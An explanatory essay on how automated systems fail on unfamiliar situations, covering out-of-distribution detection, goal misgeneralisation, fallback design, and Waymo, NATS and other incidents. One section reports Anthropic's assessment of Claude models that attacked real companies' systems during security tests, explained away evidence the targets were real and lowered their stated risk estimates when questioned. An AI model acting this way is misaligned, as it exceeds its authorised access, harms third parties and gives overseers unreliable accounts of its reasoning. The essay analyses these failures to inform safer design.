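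Li and colleagues make the more practical criticism that the detectors measure the wrong things. Methods based on class scores measure how uncertain the network is about which label to give, and methods based on features measure how unusual the input's features are. Neither tests whether the input comes from outside the training distribution, so either can give the wrong result.

For example, many ordinary ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one class, so a network's predictions for them are rightly uncertain. Detectors based on class scores could barely distinguish these photographs from unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of about 60 per cent. To test detection based on features, Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to separate dogs from cats, so the two had similar features, and the Mahalanobis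 distance scored 53.7 per cent.

Several obvious remedies have the same weakness. One is to train the network with an extra class for "anything else", like the label "other" in Uber's software. This works only if the designers can guess roughly what the unfamiliar things will look like. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

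Another remedy is to model how common each kind of input is in the training data and flag the rare ones. But rarity alone does not show that an input comes from a different distribution. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally rare among familiar inputs, but among unfamiliar ones 2 is e⁸ (about 3,000) times as common as −2. A detector based only on the first curve has to treat the two values alike.

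Designers can also tune a detector on examples of unfamiliar inputs, but the published gains are often misleading. Researchers usually tune a detector on one collection of unfamiliar images and test it on other images from the same collection. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, did this and then repeated the test with a collection not used in tuning. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the AUROC of one tuned detector fell from 94.5 to 74.7 per cent on the new collection, below the 80.8 per cent of an untuned detector. The tuned detector had mostly learned to recognise the collection it was tuned on. On ImageNet, some of the gain remained, with the tuned detector scoring 91.7 per cent on a new collection and the untuned one 89.1.

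The tests can also be faulty. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark's supposedly unfamiliar set included a class from the model's training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6 to 91.1 per cent, so some poor results are caused by faulty tests rather than bad detectors.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight models that compare images with written descriptions. They gave the models names of things outside the 1,000 classes and counted an image as unfamiliar if it matched one of these names better than any class name. With no extra names, the models accepted 77.8 per cent of the unfamiliar images as familiar on average. With about 19,600 names of near relatives of the listed classes, which another language model had suggested, they accepted 58.6 per cent. With the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, they accepted only 13.8 per cent. The models could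 distinguish familiar from unfamiliar objects well enough when someone had already listed the unfamiliar ones, but the detectors lack such a list.

Detectors are still useful because they catch many inputs that are very different from the training data, and Li and colleagues accept that networks trained on more varied data generally do better. A detector on the delivery robot would probably flag the steam but not the wet concrete, which looks too much like the pavement in its training photographs.

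### Learning the wrong goal

So far, the network has misidentified what it was looking at. A system trained by reward can also recognise its surroundings well enough to move through them skilfully and still pursue a goal its designers did not want. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it often missed the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

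The reward was correct, because it gave the agent points only for getting the coin. But in every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going to the end both earned the same 10 points, and the reward could not favour one over the other. The designers had assumed that an agent that reliably got the coin in training had learned to seek coins. The training data had no levels that would have tested this assumption, so this is a design error. If the designers had instead rewarded the agent for reaching the end of the level, the rule itself would have been wrong, and the agent would probably have behaved in much the same way.

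A success rate can hide the problem, because an agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In *CoinRun* (2023), researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. When they moved the coin, the agent did not seek it out and kept moving to the right after passing it. It still got the coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent, and the small difference could come from the trained agent's greater skill at staying alive.

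More varied training reduces the error, even if it doesn't cover every possibility. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level. This fix was easy because the researchers already knew that the coin's position mattered. In a more complicated task, the designers may not know which two goals their training fails to distinguish.

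### When AI agents took real systems for part of a test

Several incidents in 2026 raised the same questions about much more capable systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

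The test therefore had its own design error, because its safety depended on the false assumption that nothing the models did could reach the outside world. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) places the misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. When Anthropic first reported three of the incidents, on 30 July, it described them as closer to operational failures. On that account, the models attacked real targets because they misidentified them as simulated.

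The September assessment tested this explanation. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. The investigators showed separate copies of the model each output it had received from the systems it was using, without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79 per cent of these outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its steps. So it could recognise the evidence but, in context, usually explained it away or ignored it.

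An internal research model made a similar mistake to a lesser degree. It checked whether the internet was real and treated 31 per cent of the evidence as pointing to it being real. A separate copy that saw each item alone put the figure at 66 per cent. The original model concluded that it was in a complete replica of the internet.

This looks like misclassification, and that explanation fits the research model quite well, because its response depended on how it had classified the situation. The investigators replayed a late stage of its run and inserted a statement into its reasoning. The model backed off within ten steps in every replay with a statement that the target was real, but it never backed off with a statement that the internet was simulated.

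Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise, mainly because its name was similar to the fictional target's and it was reachable from the test network. The model rarely considered whether it was allowed to proceed. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to its behaviour. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it engaged with the target from 69 to 23 per cent, and an explicit instruction cut it to zero.

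Misclassification explains less of Mythos 5's behaviour. In replays of one decision point, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share in which the model said it might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the model from continuing by the same route.

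The model said its target "might be real" and stopped once it was sure, but a system should not need to be sure before it stops. When the investigators asked for a probability, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. If attacking a real company is 100 times as harmful as abandoning a test, then by the rule for the flooded road the model should stop at anything above 1 per cent. When the investigators asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 per cent, or less, and carried on. Even if its classification had been an honest mistake, it responded wrongly to its own uncertainty.

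Anthropic judged that the models had behaved in a misaligned way, through recklessness in pursuing a task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is already doing. It still called the configuration error the proximate cause. The verdict is more credible because it went against the company's interest, placing more of the blame on Anthropic's own models than the July explanation had. But the evidence has weaknesses, because other language models graded much of it and Anthropic regards its attempts to read the models' internal states as only weakly suggestive. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate the same incidents.

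These explanations are compatible because they concern different designs. The test's builders wrongly assumed that it was isolated. Anthropic's pre-release checks had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of reality and simulation and had no solution within its proper limits. The models' training may also have encouraged the mistake. Many training tasks take place in simulated surroundings, and Anthropic suggests that this may bias its models towards assuming a simulation when they are unsure. If so, simulation was like the coin at the end of the level, so constant in training that the model had little chance to learn what to do without it.

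Some of the causes look more like programming errors. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training runs, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its surroundings were simulated. Many of these runs involved faulty tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. The final training also left out some exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic omitted them partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and it now considers the omission a mistake. But it found no single root cause, and milder forms of biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on.

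Anthropic later built a simulated version of the situation and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, against 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. That was true in this test, so the result does not show what they would do if they mistook a real situation for a simulation.

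## Fallbacks: what a system does when it knows it does not recognise the situation

A system that detects an unfamiliar input still has to do something. Its designers must choose this fallback without knowing which situation will trigger it.

### When to decline

A classifier with a *reject option* can refuse to choose a label. C. K. Chow, an engineer who studied machines that read printed characters, worked out when it should refuse. Suppose that a correct label costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and declining costs *d*, some fraction of the cost of an error. If the most likely label has probability *p*, choosing it costs 1 − *p* on average, while declining always costs *d*. The classifier should therefore decline when 1 − *p* is greater than *d*, which is the same as

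*p* < 1 − *d*

Suppose the delivery robot's network labels an object a bin with 94 per cent confidence. On a wide pavement, stopping to wait for help might do 2 per cent as much harm as an error. Then *d* is 0.02 and the threshold is 98 per cent, so the robot stops and waits. Halfway across a road, waiting is more dangerous, so *d* might be 0.3. The threshold falls to 70 per cent, and the robot acts on the label. If 94 per cent of such labels are correct, acting on 1,000 of them produces 60 errors on average. Stopping every time instead would do as much harm as 20 errors on the pavement and 300 on the road.

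Chow's rule depends on the network's probabilities, which are least reliable for unfamiliar inputs. If the object is the sitting dog that the network labelled a bin, acting on the label will incur a loss of 1, but the rule estimates an average loss of 0.06.

Designers can reserve some probability for objects that are not on the list. If they think 1 object in 20 is unlisted, the 94 per cent becomes 0.95 × 94 ≈ 89 per cent, and with *d* at 0.1 the robot would now decline. But the 1 in 20 is a guess about things they have not seen. The rule is more dependable when an object could belong to either of two listed classes, such as a person half hidden behind a bin.

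### Five fallbacks and their assumptions

No response is safe in every situation, so each fallback relies on an assumption about the world.

| Fallback | Assumption that makes it safe | Situation that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Standing still here harms nobody | The robot stops on a railway crossing |
| Slow down | Extra time will bring better information, and traffic behind can slow too | A car slows in thick fog, and a lorry hits it from behind |
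| Hold the last safe state | The surroundings change slowly | The robot steers by its last clear image, and a child steps into its path |
| Hand over to a person on the spot | The person is paying attention and has time to act | The car alerts a sleeping driver two seconds before a collision |
| Ask a remote operator | The connection works, and an operator is free | One event makes hundreds of machines ask at once |

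Designers often combine these fallbacks. Driverless cars that are unsure what to do generally stop and ask for remote help, as Koopman told Fortune (2025). This works only if the car can stand safely until the operator answers. Moving to a safer place first can also go wrong, as it did when a Cruise car pulled over with a woman underneath it.

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons also combines two fallbacks. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Ending the engagement is safe unless people are depending on the weapon to stop an incoming missile. Asking an operator requires a communications link, which an enemy may jam.

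This fallback also has a narrow trigger. A weapon that misidentifies an unfamiliar civilian lorry as a listed target may be well within its time and area limits, so the fallback would not make it stop or request instructions.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

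A car could also request that a person confirm its choice before it crossed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they worked well in smaller outages. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for answers on streets that were already congested.

Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose ten operators each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 20 a minute. They can keep up with 15 requests a minute, but if an outage raises this to 40, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait 15 minutes.

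*Expect the Unexpected* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2021) described this weakness in relation to household robots. It applies a theory by the engineer David Woods that every person or machine has a limited capacity to adapt, and that one way they break down is when problems grow faster than anyone can respond to them. In the paper's example, a robot starts a fire in a shopping centre, and its owner cannot get through to the manufacturer's call centre because worried customers are already calling it.

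City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). That is about one for every four or five dark signals crossed, but the backlog may not have caused all of them, since cars also stop in ordinary gridlock. The SFMTA, the city's transport agency, told the state regulator about three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, but warned that the city's records could not provide a complete account.

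Waymo was also slow to answer its telephone line for emergency services. The city's emergency department called it 31 times, and staff spent 53 minutes on hold at least once, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo blamed the surge in remote-assistance requests for delays in responding to both its cars and the emergency line, according to the SFCTA, the county transport authority. Waymo and the city also agreed that the company relied too much on emergency workers to move its disabled cars.

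The situation list included dark traffic lights, and the response to them was reasonable. The fallback, however, was based on the false assumption that requests for help would arrive at a manageable rate. That is plausible when cars need help for unrelated reasons, but a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same reason at once. Waymo later told the state regulator that the combination of circumstances was a novel challenge for its fleet. Koopman saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure". Both descriptions fit a design error in the whole service, which includes the operators as well as the cars.

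Stanford's Center for Internet and Society published a commentary pointing out that some of the stalled cars were blocking others. Operators might have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

A fixed confidence threshold for asking an operator works badly here because, under Chow's rule, the threshold should fall as the penalty for asking rises. Suppose a wrong decision has a penalty of 1. If an operator answers within ten seconds, asking might have a penalty of 0.01, and a car should ask whenever it is less than 99 per cent sure. If the answer takes 15 minutes and the car is blocking a junction, the penalty might be 0.2, and the threshold falls to 80 per cent. A car that is 90 per cent sure should therefore ask in the first case and cross in the second. The penalty also depends on how many other cars are asking, because their requests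 lengthen the wait.

Waymo eventually paused its service in the area and had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo said at the hearing that it had not done so immediately because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations.

Within days Waymo announced updates that give its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This is better than lowering the threshold, because a reported power cut is good evidence that a dark traffic light has only lost power. The updates would help less if some other event, such as an earthquake, made many cars uncertain at once. Waymo also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for emergency workers. In May 2026 it gave the state regulator more information about how it protects passengers during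 operational disruptions, according to CPUC (2026).

### A flight plan that stopped two computers

Engineers often add a second copy of a system to protect against failure, but on 28 August 2023 one flight plan stopped both copies of the UK's flight-planning system within about 20 seconds. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains how this happened.

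Airlines file a plan for each flight, listing the waypoints on its route. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, converts the plan to a European format and adds more waypoints. A computer at NATS, the company that controls the UK's airspace, then works out which part of the route is in the UK and sends the details to air traffic controllers.

That day's plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, complied with international rules. The program correctly found where the aircraft would enter UK airspace. To find where it would leave, the program looked for a waypoint near the border that was also in the airline's original plan. It rejected the first two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

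The program had therefore produced a route that left the UK before entering it. It detected that this was impossible and disconnected itself so that controllers would not receive corrupt data. The backup took over, processed the same plan, made the same error and disconnected itself too.

The two computers had separate power supplies and data feeds and stood in separate rooms, so a fire or a failed cable would probably have stopped only one of them. But they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. As with Ariane 5's twin measuring units, the second computer protected against a broken part, but not against a false assumption or coding error that both shared.

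Both kinds of mistake contributed to this failure. NATS's design document covered duplicate waypoint names, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that logic when it wrote the code. According to the company's own investigation, NATS had described the necessary steps in a guide without turning all of them into formal requirements. The omission was a coding error, or close to one. The backup arrangement was a design error, because it relied on the second computer not being stopped by whatever stopped the first. NATS and the manufacturer said the backup was mainly for hardware failures. The manufacturer accepted, with hindsight, that the design should not have passed the backup a plan that had already stopped the main computer.

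Two further fallbacks limited the harm. The controllers' system stored four hours of flight data, so it could keep using the last good data for a while, but this became less accurate as aircraft changed their routes and times. Staff could also enter plans by hand, at about 60 an hour compared with the usual 800 at busy times. They concentrated on updating flights already in the air, and NATS restricted the number of flights to what staff could handle.

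Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the failure, but it disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people. The review put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million. The fallbacks protected aircraft in flight rather than passengers' travel plans, as NATS intended.

Restarting the computers did not help. A separate messaging system kept each plan in its queue until the flight-planning system had processed it, which never happened with this one. Each time engineers restored the connection, the messaging system resent the plan and the computers shut down again. More than four hours passed before NATS contacted the manufacturer, which found a solution within about 30 minutes. Engineers isolated the plan, and automatic processing resumed that afternoon.

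The review concluded that the system should have had a better way to handle such a plan, for example by quarantining it and processing the others. NATS argued that the software could not determine whether the problem was confined to one plan or affected many. The manufacturer added that losing a message could corrupt later updates to the same flight.

The software could set aside the first plan that fails and shut down only if the next one fails too, which could address much of NATS's objection. The system had processed over 15 million plans without encountering this problem. If 1 plan in 15 million causes it, and such plans arrive independently, the chance that two particular plans both cause it is about 1 in 225 trillion, so a second failure would almost certainly mean a wider fault. The manufacturer's objection is harder to meet, because somebody would still have to enter the missing flight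 by hand before a controller needed it.

### Programs written separately

Another remedy is to give the backup different software. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write programs from the same specification, and the system runs them all and uses the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, the majority will rarely be wrong.

Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million randomly generated cases and compared their outputs with those of a program they had already tested extensively.

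The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right in 99 per cent of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 127 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Some programmers had made the same mistake. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. When they do, the angle at any one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer allowed for only one of these angles. The specification was clear, but they had not thought through the geometry. The shared faults were often in programs from different universities, so students copying from their neighbours cannot explain them all.

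Voting still made the system much more reliable than a single program, but much less reliable than it would have been if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the average program failed about 700 times in a million cases and the average group of three about 40 times. With three independent programs of that reliability, a majority would fail only once or twice in a million cases.

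The reply was part of a dispute with Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several former students. They objected that Knight and Leveson had used a small problem, a casual development process and too little testing. Avižienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. The critics also cited their own study, in which few of the faults were identical.

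Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' earlier experiments, at least where failure rates had been published. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. This seems right, since a vote compares only the programs' answers, not the causes of their errors. The reply gives only one side of the dispute, but a NASA-led study of 20 other programs also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. One of the critics, John Kelly, worked on that study.

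Knight and Leveson acknowledged that they tested only one application and that the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. They concluded that the assumption of independence failed for this application, but did not claim that the method never works.

Different software also costs more. NATS uses it in its most safety-critical systems, such as radar, but gave the cost of development, integration and safety checks as the main reason for not using it in flight planning. Language models now write code cheaply, and people have begun using them to produce many versions from one specification, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The savings may not extend to integration and safety checks. Versions written by one model may also share mistakes, as the students' programs did.

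None of this helps when the specification itself omits a situation. If 27 teams wrote the delivery robot's software and each correctly implemented the table that omits wet concrete, the vote would be unanimous and the robot would drive into the concrete.

### General responses to the unexpected

People often cope with situations that nobody prepared them for. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) proposed ways to build some of this ability into machines.

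One proposal is to write general rules, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down", that each machine carries out in its own way. A car on a motorway might reduce its speed, while a delivery vehicle in a factory yard might stop at once. Another proposal is to let the machine investigate. If an unknown object blocks the factory vehicle's path, the vehicle could look for similar images online or nudge the object gently to find out whether it is an empty cardboard box.

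Marron and colleagues also want machines to detect when they are repeating a failed action, instead of persisting like a fly that keeps trying to escape through a closed window. In the air traffic failure, the messaging system kept sending a plan that had already stopped both computers. A limit on failed attempts would have ended the resending, even if nobody had foreseen two waypoints called DVL.

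A machine could also imitate others. If a driverless car's lane is empty and the next lane has a long queue, the car should probably join the queue, because the empty lane may be blocked further on. This assumes that the other drivers have information the car lacks. During the San Francisco power cut, a car that joined a queue might have ended up behind another stalled robotaxi.

Finally, a machine should be able to accept help it has not asked for. A passer-by should be able to warn it of danger, and a control centre should be able to override it. If the machine is stuck without a connection, a display or even a printed sticker could show people what it is and whom to contact.

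These principles can spare designers from listing every danger, but somebody still has to define which sensor readings count as "danger" or "not understood". Neither definition would catch the wet concrete. The delivery robot could test the ground with a probe as it went, but this would make each delivery very slow. The paper illustrates its principles with examples and calls the list preliminary, so they are best read as proposals whose benefits still need to be measured.

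Underwater robots need such abilities more than most, because they often cannot call an operator. In 2026 Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, noted that robots' recovery strategies are often fixed responses to failures their developers foresaw. They studied reports from about 450 deployments of Sentry, a deep-sea research robot, covering some 5,400 hours, to find out what goes wrong. They describe each failure by its cause, the conditions it happened in and its effect on the mission, so that a robot's planning software could use the description to choose a response.

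Two language models each sorted the 387 cases and agreed on 264 of them, or 68 per cent. Thierauf and Scheutz settled the rest by hand. The broad pattern of causes was similar for both models, with mechanical and electrical failures the most common, but the finer categories are less certain.

On one dive, a methane sensor fixed to Sentry's recovery hook created uneven drag, and the robot had trouble holding its course above 0.6 metres a second. It completed the planned survey, but its path wandered considerably. Afterwards, its operators decided to keep later surveys at or below that speed. To make the same adjustment during the dive, Sentry would have had to detect that it wandered only above that speed, and slow down without identifying the sensor as the cause. Thierauf and Scheutz offer their scheme as a basis for building robots that can do this.

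## Cases that are hard to sort, and how investigators sort them

The two language models sorted about a third of the deep-sea robot Sentry's failures differently. Human investigators also disagree, often because the evidence fits both a programming error and a design error. Asking three questions settles many of these cases and, in the others, clarifies what the investigators disagree about.

### Three questions

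Investigators first check whether the designers provided for the situation. They can look for it in the specification or, for a learned system, in the training data. If it is missing, the failure involves a design error, whatever the system did next.

If the situation is listed, investigators check whether the system recognised it, often by reading the labels it logged. When a system recognises a listed situation and still behaves badly, the response contains a programming error. When it fails to recognise one, the cause may be a design error, such as the false assumption that the camera can see through drizzle. A typing mistake in the code that checks for pedestrians fits neither definition well, because pedestrians are listed but the robot does not recognise this one. It is grouped with programming errors because anyone who compared the code with the specification would find it.

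Finally, investigators ask what is the smallest change that would have prevented the outcome. This helps when several errors are candidates, but the change must work for every situation of the same kind without making the system worse in others. For example, the smallest change that would have kept the delivery robot out of the wet concrete was to cancel that morning's delivery, but that doesn't explain why the robot entered it.

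| Failure of the delivery robot | On the list? | Recognised? | Smallest change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts braking 0.2 metres from a pedestrian | Yes | Yes | Correct one number | Programming |
| Steers close past a crouching child | Only upright, moving people | No | Widen the test for pedestrians | Design |
| Sinks into wet concrete | No | No | Tell the route planner about building sites | Design |

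### How one study sorted robot failures

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the smallest change as their sorting rule in *Embodied Turing Machines*, a study of a simulated two-armed robot. AI coding agents wrote the robot's programs in advance, and no AI model ran while the robot worked. The programs recorded what they measured and decided at every step, so their failures are unusually easy to trace. The robot failed in roughly 2,000 of 6,300 test episodes across 42 tasks, such as stacking bowls and folding shirts.

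The researchers read the record of a failed episode from the start and looked for the first error from which the robot never recovered. They then assigned the failure to one of four classes, based on the smallest change that would have prevented it. If the record contained no clues, they labelled the failure "unknown".

| Class | Example | Nearest category here |
|---|---|---|
| Perception error | The program takes a dartboard for a headset | Misclassification |
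| Contact error | The gripper closes on a shirt's hem, and the cloth slips out | Design error |
| Incomplete logic | The robot stops after one push, although its own check finds a cube still turned | Programming error |
| Poor code design | A fixed size threshold filters out a small watch | Often a design error |

Perception and contact errors made up 62 per cent of the failures, and the two classes of faulty logic made up 37 per cent. These figures are not the shares of design errors and programming errors. The size threshold, for example, worked for the objects its author had in mind but failed on a smaller one. This failure reflects a gap in what the author anticipated, but it counts as faulty logic because the repair is in the code.

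Another of the study's results provides a rough check on the labels. The program succeeded in 63 per cent of episodes when it measured the objects itself, and in 83 per cent when the simulator gave it their true positions. Perfect measurement therefore removed 20 of the 37 percentage points of failure, or 54 per cent. That is close to the 62 per cent that the researchers attributed to measurement, and one would expect it to be lower, because a shirt can still slip when its position is known exactly.

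Hu and colleagues state that the labels are judgements. A program's log records only its measurements, which may not match what happened, so they checked their examples against video. They also ruled out any repair that needed a new sensor, and a different rule would have produced different labels. For example, if the delivery robot's makers could add a probe to test the ground, the smallest change that handles wet concrete would be to the robot instead of the route planning.

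Giving each failure exactly one class works less well for large accidents. The loss of the satellite Hitomi involved both a design error, the stuck estimate, and a coding slip, the wrong signs in the thruster table. An investigator looking for the first error would choose the stuck estimate, while one looking for the smallest change would choose the wrong signs. Because both errors were present, an investigator should ask the three questions about each one separately.

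### The school bus and the rule about keeping out of the way

US drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and the stop sign on its side is extended. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped or slowed for such a bus and then set off again too early.

The cars had a rule against obstructing "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. While a car waited, its software could classify the car as obstructing the school bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way.

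This rule existed before the problem appeared. Waymo wrote that the behaviour began only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known case followed on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 traffic citations to the defect and reported no collisions.

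School buses with their stop arms out were on the situation list, and the cars recognised them at least well enough to stop. But the software also classified the car as being in somebody's way. If that was wrong, as it presumably was when the bus was standing still to let children on, the software had misclassified a second situation. Engineers might then have prevented the outcome by correcting the prediction behind the error, or by changing the priorities so that a car waiting for a school bus stayed put regardless of any other classification.

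Waymo changed the priorities, which supports calling this a programming error. The choice makes sense because predictions will sometimes be wrong, and a car with the right priorities can tolerate that. The wrong priority had probably been harmless because it seldom applied. Suppose the software wrongly concluded that the car was blocking a bus at 1 stop in 10,000 before the update and at 1 in 100 afterwards. A fleet that met 500 stopped school buses a day would have driven off too early once every 20 days before the update and five times a day after it, even though the priority rule had not changed.

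Alternatively, the designers may have ranked the rules as they did because they assumed that a car waiting for a school bus would never appear to be in its way. The August release would then have made that assumption false, much as Ariane 5's trajectory invalidated an assumption in software written for Ariane 4. Waymo left the cause field of its filing blank, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone had considered the combination.

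### What the later violations suggest

The school-bus incidents continued after the update. Austin's school district issued a 20th citation after Waymo said it had fixed the software, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update.

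Most of the incidents happened after the update, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because that period was much longer. If there were 10 incidents a month for two months before the update and 3 a month for ten months after it, 30 of the 50 incidents would come after the update, even though it had cut the monthly rate by 70 per cent. Waymo also told reporters that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Still, Waymo had either not fully repaired the defect it described or not found every reason why its cars passed school buses.

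One later case clearly happened in a different way. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop, and the account doesn't mention an automated driving system in any of them.

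Changing the priority between waiting and clearing the way would not have helped, because on this account the car moved off after the remote worker gave it a wrong answer. The smallest change would have been a correct answer, but no company can guarantee that. Keeping the car still while its sensors detect an extended stop arm, even if a person says otherwise, would work for the whole class of situations. This points to a design error in the fallback, which relied on the remote worker to be right. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

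The incident that started NHTSA's investigation is also hard to classify. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a Waymo car that came out of a side street on the bus's right, crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. The car may have been attempting to clear the way, or it may have failed to recognise that a stop arm applies to a car approaching from the side.

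Waymo's first diagnosis may well have been right for the 12 citations it covered, but several different errors can lead a vehicle to pass a school bus. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) wrote to Waymo on NHTSA's behalf about 19 incidents in Austin alone and asked whether the company had a software fix. An investigator who finds the smallest change that would have prevented one of these incidents has to check it against each of the others before concluding that the same error caused them all.

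### The officer out of sight

In November 2026 Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles because of how they responded to police officers directing traffic. The recall, 26E087, followed a collision on 8 May. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises the company's filing, a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross-traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

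Whether this situation was on the list depends on how the investigator describes it. The list included "an officer signals the car to stop", since the car stopped when signalled, but it may not have included "an officer who has signalled the car to stop is now hidden". If the investigator treats each moment as a new situation, the car met an unlisted one and classified it as an ordinary clear junction, which is a design error. If the order to stop remains part of the situation until somebody cancels it, the car classified the situation correctly but ended its response too soon, which is a programming error.

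The second description is better, because a passing lorry does not cancel a police officer's order. The smallest change would be for the car to store the order and stay still until the officer waves it on. The robot programs that Hu and colleagues studied also store information they will need later. In one task, the robot covers three coloured cubes with identical cups and must later uncover them in a given sequence. The program stores each cube's colour before the cup hides it, and it succeeded in every test episode.

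However, a stored order needs a way to end. If the officer drives away while a bus blocks the view, a robotaxi that waits for the officer to wave it on may stay stopped indefinitely. The designers could make the order expire after 30 seconds without a sighting of the officer, but that is safe only if officers rarely stay hidden for longer. Fixing this programming error therefore adds an assumption about the world that a later situation could make false.

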